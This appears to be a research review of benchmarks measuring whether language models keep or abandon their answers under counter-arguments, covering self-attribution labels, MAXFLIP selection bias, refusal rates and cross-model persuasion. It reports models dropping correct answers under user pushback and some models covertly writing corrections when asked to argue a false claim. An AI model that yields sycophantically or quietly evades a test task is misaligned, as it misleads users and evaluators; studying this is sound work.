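A factorial design tests every combination of several factors. For self-attribution, four factors matter.

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Who generated the argument | The tested model, another model |
| Where the argument stands | User turn, assistant turn |
| What the label says | No label, a note without an author, "by you", "by another model" |
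| Which answer the argument supports | The right one, a wrong one |

This gives 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each question, plus an exact repeat and a neutral request to reconsider. The first answer should stay visible throughout. Researchers could also add an expert label as a fifth label.

Some versions will support the model's first answer instead of opposing it, to show whether a label makes a source more persuasive in general or only increases the effect of disagreement. In Tang and Lin's test of the expert label, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer 8.0 points more often with the label when the source disagreed and 10.2 points less often when it agreed, so the label gave the source more influence in both cases. For GPT-4o mini, the label raised the rate of changed answers by 4.4 points after disagreement and made no difference after agreement.

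Consistency should be measured on paired items, with each version using the same question, the same stored first answer and, within each author and side, the same argument. GPT-4o mini changed 154 answers only when the disagreement was labeled as coming from an expert, and 17 only when it was anonymous. These counts give a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 points for the difference. With separate sets of questions, the margin would have been about 2.2 points, and matching the precision of the paired design would have taken about three times as many questions in each set.

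Pairing also reveals changes that cancel out. Claude Sonnet 4's net increase of 52 flips came from 112 answers that changed only with the expert label and 60 that changed only without it. Some of these differences are probably random, because the researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.7. Running one version twice would show how many to expect by chance.

**Matched labels.** Notes that differ only in the author they name are nearly the same length, so there is no need to even them out with filler text, which may itself affect the answer.

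A label can't add much to an argument that already overturns 97% of a model's answers, and it could add even less to arguments chosen for their persuasiveness, such as those in MAXFLIP. Researchers could use weaker arguments for such a model. They could also measure the probability of each answer, which can change even when the answer doesn't. Tang and Lin did this for Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the log-odds of the opposing answer rose by 0.17 after reflection (multiplying the odds by about 1.2), 1.15 after anonymous disagreement (about 3.2) and 1.68 after expert disagreement (about 5.4).

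Arguments attributed to the model should include ones it produced while trying to answer the question, because inserted examples can hide the effect of authorship, as they did when models rated their own code. Researchers can ask each question many times and keep the replies in which the model reached another answer without instructions to defend it. A note saying that the model reached this conclusion earlier would then be true. This method works only for questions on which the model's answers vary, so researchers need to test the other labels and authors on those same questions.

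### What existing stability benchmarks leave out

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) responded to models' answers to 200 mathematics and reasoning questions with "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" and counted changes in both directions. The wording had a large effect that differed between models. GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 of its 133 correct answers after "Are you sure?" and 30 after "You are wrong!", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 9 of its 131 after "Are you sure?" and 93 after "You are wrong!"

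These counts are more useful than the benchmark's overall score. Each question earns two points if both answers are correct, one if only one is, and none if both are wrong. The score is therefore the average of the first and second accuracy. GPT-5.2 scored 50 after "Are you sure?" because its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 33.5%. A model that changed 20 correct answers to wrong ones and 20 wrong answers to correct ones would score the same as if it had changed nothing, although Saadat and Nemzer say the score reflects the full pattern of changes.

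By their counts, Gemini 3 Pro corrected 7 of 31 wrong answers after "Are you sure?" and lost 2 of 169 correct ones. The correction rate was about 19 times the loss rate, well above the break-even ratio of 5.5. After "You are wrong!", the ratio was only 4.3 and accuracy fell.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that captures smaller changes. It presents three challenges in all six possible orders and measures how much the model's support for its first answer changes. Increases and decreases both add to the total, so it doesn't show whether the challenges strengthened or weakened that support.

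| Study | Asked again without a challenge? | Argument? | Source label | Wrong first answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikeghbal and colleagues | No | Yes | None or self | No |
| Saadat and Nemzer | No | No | None | Yes |
| Tang and Lin | Yes | In some tests | Other assistant or expert | Yes |
| Qu and colleagues | Only with unsure peers | No | Peers with or without titles | Yes |
| Shu | Yes, as a second look | Excerpts in the full debate | Anonymous peers | Yes |

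The only study in the table with a self-label has no condition that repeats the question without a challenge, and none that starts from a wrong first answer. Adding a self-label to Tang and Lin's test may be the quickest way to fill this gap, since they have released their prompts, arguments and stored answers. The test would also need an argument with no stated source, and it would have to show the model its first answer, which their cleanest test left out.

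## What can a model's own counter-arguments test, and what do they miss?

Testing whether models keep their answers requires many arguments against those answers. People rarely argue for the wrong options on an exam question, and paying them to write thousands of such arguments would be slow and expensive. Nikeghbal and colleagues instead had each model write the arguments it would later face. With three wrong options per question and four argument lengths per option, their 2,052 questions required about 24,600 arguments from each model. Each argument addresses a particular question and option, whereas a stock challenge such as "Are you sure?" gives the model no reasons to assess.

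The drawback is that the model influences its own test. Its flip rate depends on both how easily it gives up an answer and how well it argues, so a model that argues well faces a harder test than one that argues poorly. The model can also refuse to write some arguments, which leaves them out of the test.

### Refusing to argue for a wrong answer

Llama-3.1-8B replied with the fixed refusal phrase 41.3% of the time and GPT-5.1 only 0.1%.

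| Model | Refused to argue | Flips, own arguments | Flips, other models' arguments | Flips, MAXFLIP | Share of MAXFLIP written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.3% | 96.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.1% | 79.3% | 83.3% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.0% | 71.9% | 61.7% | 84.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.3% | 45.8% | 48.8% | 69.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.1% | 21.3% | 15.5% | 23.6% | 24.4% |
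| Gemma-4-26B | 4.6% | 20.7% | 18.1% | 31.2% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.1% | 15.7% | 13.6% | 28.1% | 15.9% |

(The first two columns of flip rates are for unlabelled ten-sentence arguments. MAXFLIP is a selection of the most effective arguments. The published shares in the last column add up to 96.1%.)

A model that refuses to defend a wrong option won't necessarily resist arguments for it. Llama-3.1-8B refused most often and also gave up almost every answer, while GPT-5.1 wrote nearly every argument requested and kept most of its answers. Across all seven models, those that refused more also tended to flip more (a rank correlation of about 0.6), but with so few models that could easily be chance. Qwen3.5-35B, which changed its answers least, had the third-highest refusal rate.

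Refusals were also a poor sign that a model had answered the question correctly. Qwen3.5-4B showed the largest difference, refusing 12.3% of the time on questions it answered correctly and 6.1% on the others. Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly less often on questions it answered correctly (40.5% against 43.3%).

The flip rate counts only answers for which the model wrote a counter-argument, so refusals change which answers it covers. On questions it answered correctly, Qwen3.5-35B refused 14.0% of the requests for an argument. Its flip rate over all argument lengths was 17.5%. With the refused requests included, the rate would be about 15% if none of the missing arguments had changed its answer and about 29% if all of them had. GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-26B both had rates of about 23%, which is within that range, so this test alone can't show which of the three models is least likely to change its answer.

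For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives a range of 58% to 98%. Nikeghbal and colleagues call the model's measured rate of 97.3% a lower bound because it comes only from questions the model could answer. However, refusals may make this rate too high. Models flipped more often in subjects where they wrote wrong arguments more readily, which suggests that the missing arguments would have been less effective than those tested. Still, other models' arguments overturned 99.0% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, so its refusals probably don't explain its high flip rate.

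Newer models create a further problem by not saying when they decline to argue for a claim. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine automated persuasion tests on 15 models in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. In one test, a model writes a paragraph to convince another model of a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the claim instead of supporting it. Claude Fable 5.1 declined openly or indirectly 84% of the time. Among the paragraphs that did support the claim, GPT-5.6 Sol's succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models.

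If a model like this wrote its own counter-arguments, many of them might not challenge its answer, and the model would seem steadier than it is. The prompt in *Who Flips?* makes evasion harder because the argument must begin by stating that the wrong option is correct. Anyone repeating the test with current models would still need to check the content of the arguments, because a search for the refusal phrase would miss indirect refusals.

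### Persuasive models and easily swayed models

To separate arguing from yielding, Nikeghbal and colleagues also challenged each model with the other six models' arguments. Testing every combination of length, label, source and target would have taken more than 1.7 million calls to the models, so they used only unlabelled ten-sentence arguments. The results form a grid with a row for each model that wrote arguments and a column for each model that faced them. Two averages summarise it:

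epistemic porosity of model B = average flip rate in B's column, leaving out B's own arguments

epistemic authority of model A = average flip rate in A's row, leaving out A as a target

Porosity measures how often other models sway a model, and authority measures how often it sways them. Llama-3.1-8B has a porosity of 99%, the average of the six flip rates in its column, one for each model that argued against it. Its authority is the lowest of any model at 24%, the average of the six flip rates in its row, one for each model it argued against.

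Row averages are not directly comparable because each source has a different set of targets. Llama-3.1-8B's average excludes itself, the easiest target, while GPT-5.1's includes it. GPT-5.1's row average is at least 57%, more than twice Llama-3.1-8B's. But the published column averages imply that the other sources averaged about 43% against Llama-3.1-8B's six targets and up to 54% against GPT-5.1's. Against the same targets, Llama-3.1-8B's arguments were therefore about 19 points less effective than other models', and GPT-5.1's were at least 3 or 4 points more effective.

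The 19-point gap conflicts with another published figure, a range of at most 10 points within each column. That range may have been calculated without Llama-3.1-8B's arguments.

The researchers then attributed 76.7% of the variance in flip rates to which model faced the argument (the target), 12.0% to which model wrote it, and 9.3% to the subject of the question. These shares depend on the choice of models. Average flip rates ranged from 13.6% to 99.0%, and in a study of only the three steadiest models, the target would explain much less of the variance. Some of the 12.0% may also come from the unequal sets of targets.

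*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) offers some independent support for the general pattern. It had eight models argue with one another about ambiguous moral scenarios and found that they differed far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. Llama-3.1-8B was again among the most easily swayed.

### When a model's own arguments make the test harder

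GPT-5.1 gave up more of its correct answers when shown its own counter-arguments than when shown other models', while Llama-3.3-70B did the reverse. GPT-5.1's arguments also had an above-average effect on other models, so a ranking based on self-written arguments penalises it at least partly for arguing well.

Persuasive skill doesn't explain every case. Qwen3.5-4B was not among the three most persuasive models, yet its own arguments overturned its answers 10.2 percentage points more often than other models' arguments did. Its arguments may rest on misconceptions that it is especially prone to. Refusals could also contribute, because if the model refused to argue for the options it was least likely to accept, its own arguments would cover only the ones it was more likely to accept.

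Confident wording doesn't seem to make an argument succeed. In *Who Flips?*, the arguments that failed contained more expressions of certainty, such as "clearly" and "undoubtedly", than those that succeeded. This is only a correlation, and models may use more of these words when their arguments have less substance.

### MAXFLIP and the selection problem

Nikeghbal and colleagues built the MAXFLIP benchmark from the cross-model arguments. For each question, they kept the argument that flipped the most models, choosing at random when arguments tied. These arguments raised flip rates by an average of 11.3 points compared with a model's own arguments. The increase was 23.6 points for Qwen3.5-9B but only 2.4 points for GPT-5.1, where it was not statistically significant.

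The researchers selected the arguments using the same seven models on which they then measured the gain. This produces a gain even when all the arguments are equally good. Suppose a question has seven arguments, each with a 20% chance of flipping any given model's answer. If we test them all on one model and keep an argument that flipped its answer whenever there is one, that model's flip rate appears to rise from 20% to 79% (1 − 0.8⁷). The effect is smaller if we instead keep the argument that flipped the most of the seven models. The chosen arguments would then flip those seven models about 41% of the time, but would still flip a new model only 20% of the time.

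The example is exaggerated, because real arguments differ in quality and a good one tends to work on several models. But it shows why the published gains can't be used to predict the gain for a model outside the original seven. Rerunning the same seven would not reveal the problem, because at temperature 0 they would mostly repeat their earlier answers, including those that depended on how one model happened to react to one argument.

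The comparison is also uneven because a model's ordinary flip rate averages over arguments for all the wrong options, while MAXFLIP keeps one argument per question and can therefore select the one for the most tempting option. Some of the gain may come from this selection and would appear even if a single model had written all the arguments. Nikeghbal and colleagues conclude that pooling arguments from several models makes the challenges stronger. To test this, they would need to compare MAXFLIP with the best argument per question from each source alone.

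Errors in the answer key can inflate any flip rate, but they are a particular problem for MAXFLIP. If the key marks a wrong answer as correct, an argument for the true answer will probably flip many models, so MAXFLIP will tend to select it.

Earlier work on test sets built to defeat a particular model found similar problems. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used one model at a time to filter out the easy examples from four datasets. On one dataset, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Scores fell furthest for models built on the same base as the filtering model, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. The remaining examples were also disproportionately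 ones on which human annotators disagreed.

Choosing each argument using six models and testing it on the seventh would give a fairer estimate of MAXFLIP's effect. Leaving out a whole model family at a time would be safer, since three of the seven models belong to the Qwen family. The released challenge records may be enough to do this without new model calls. Models released since then would provide a stricter test.

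Until someone does this, MAXFLIP is most useful as a stress test. It shows that wrong arguments could overturn many answers that had survived a model's own challenge. It also changes the ranking of the steadiest models. With self-written arguments, Qwen3.5-35B ranks first and GPT-5.1 third, but GPT-5.1 ranks first on MAXFLIP. GPT-5.1 also wrote the largest share of the selected arguments, so a model that is good at finding weaknesses in an answer isn't necessarily swayed by the same arguments.

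### Arguments that models reached by themselves

The models in *Who Flips?* were told to write their arguments, whereas Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, used other models' own answers to the questions. They asked a range of models questions from five multiple-choice datasets and paired each answer from eight of those models with a conflicting answer from another model. The model under test was initially right in about half of the pairs and the challenger was right in the rest, so the experiment measures harmful and useful changes together.

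| Challenge | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The other model's full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| About half of that reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| The other model's answer alone | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is …" | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be …" | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Both answers side by side, for the model to judge | 31.1% | 55.7% |

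(Averages over eight models. The figures in the last row follow from the results for each model.)

Kim and Khashabi found that more reasoning made a challenge more effective for all eight models, whereas in *Who Flips?* longer arguments raised the flip rates of only some models. These findings are compatible because Kim and Khashabi compared challenges that gave reasons with challenges that gave fewer or none, while even the shortest argument in *Who Flips?* was a one-sentence case for the wrong option.

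The most effective challenge asserted, without giving reasons, that the answer should be something else. It overturned three quarters of the correct answers, far more than a full chain of reasoning did. The formal challenges asked the model to assess the other answer alongside its own earlier analysis, which may explain some of the difference.

Models also abandoned more of their correct answers when the rival reasoning came as a user's reply (45.2%) than when they saw their own answer and the rival answer side by side in a single message (31.1%). Only GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern. Nikeghbal and colleagues describe their design as isolating the content of an argument from overt social pressure. Their challenge avoids phrases such as "I think you're wrong", but it still arrives as a user's reply, and these results suggest that this alone makes models more likely to abandon a correct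 answer.

The content of a counter-argument also matters. Kim and Khashabi had a separate model score the reasoning on both sides of 319 disputes on a 25-point scale. On average, the challenger's reasoning scored 0.89 points higher than the tested model's when the tested model changed its answer, and 2.58 points lower when it didn't. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) likewise attributes the effect of one-sided arguments on polemical questions to their content, regardless of how many there are.

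These challenges are closer to honest disagreement, but they have their own selection problem. Wrong challenges come only from models that got the question wrong, so weaker models supply more of them, and models whose answers the others share provide few pairs. The balance of right and wrong answers is also artificial. Full reasoning corrected wrong answers about 1.5 times as often as it overturned right ones. At that ratio, it raises accuracy only for a model that is right less than about 60% of the time.

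### Would people's arguments have the same effect?

Arguments that persuade models may differ from those that persuade people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that changed it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other hadn't. Eight models played the original poster, read each reply separately and judged whether it would change their view.

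The best model, GPT-5.5, matched the poster's verdict in 58.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. Both people and models were more receptive to longer replies and replies with links. But people favoured replies that used words absent from the original post, while models favoured replies whose wording was close to the post's.

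Role-playing is different from abandoning one's own answer, and forum opinions can't be checked against an answer key. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a benchmark selected for its effect on models contains the objections that people would find persuasive or think to raise. They also suggest that different models could argue in similar ways, so pooling their arguments would add less variety than the number of models implies.

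### What each kind of challenge can establish

Self-written arguments work well for comparisons within one model, such as showing it the same argument with and without a label, or before and after a change in training. An experimenter also needs them to test the label "you wrote this" without deceiving the model. They are a poor basis for ranking models, because each model is shown different arguments.

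To rank models, researchers should give them all the same arguments on questions that they all answered correctly. Models outside the ranking should write these arguments, and someone should check that each argument defends its assigned option. The ranking would show how well the models withstand that set of model-written arguments. To measure persuasiveness instead, researchers should have every model try to persuade the same set of targets. Even then, rankings may not carry over to other tasks. Across the eight reliable tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, the average rank correlation between tests was only 0.25, or 0.34 without refusals and empty replies.

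Only human-written challenges can show how a model responds to the objections its users raise, which may be brief, mistaken in unexpected ways, or right. Nikeghbal and colleagues list human-written challenges among the cases they did not test. Researchers could test models on a few hundred questions with human arguments for both right and wrong options. If the models ranked in about the same order as they do with model-written arguments, there would be better grounds for using the cheaper model-written arguments in large tests.
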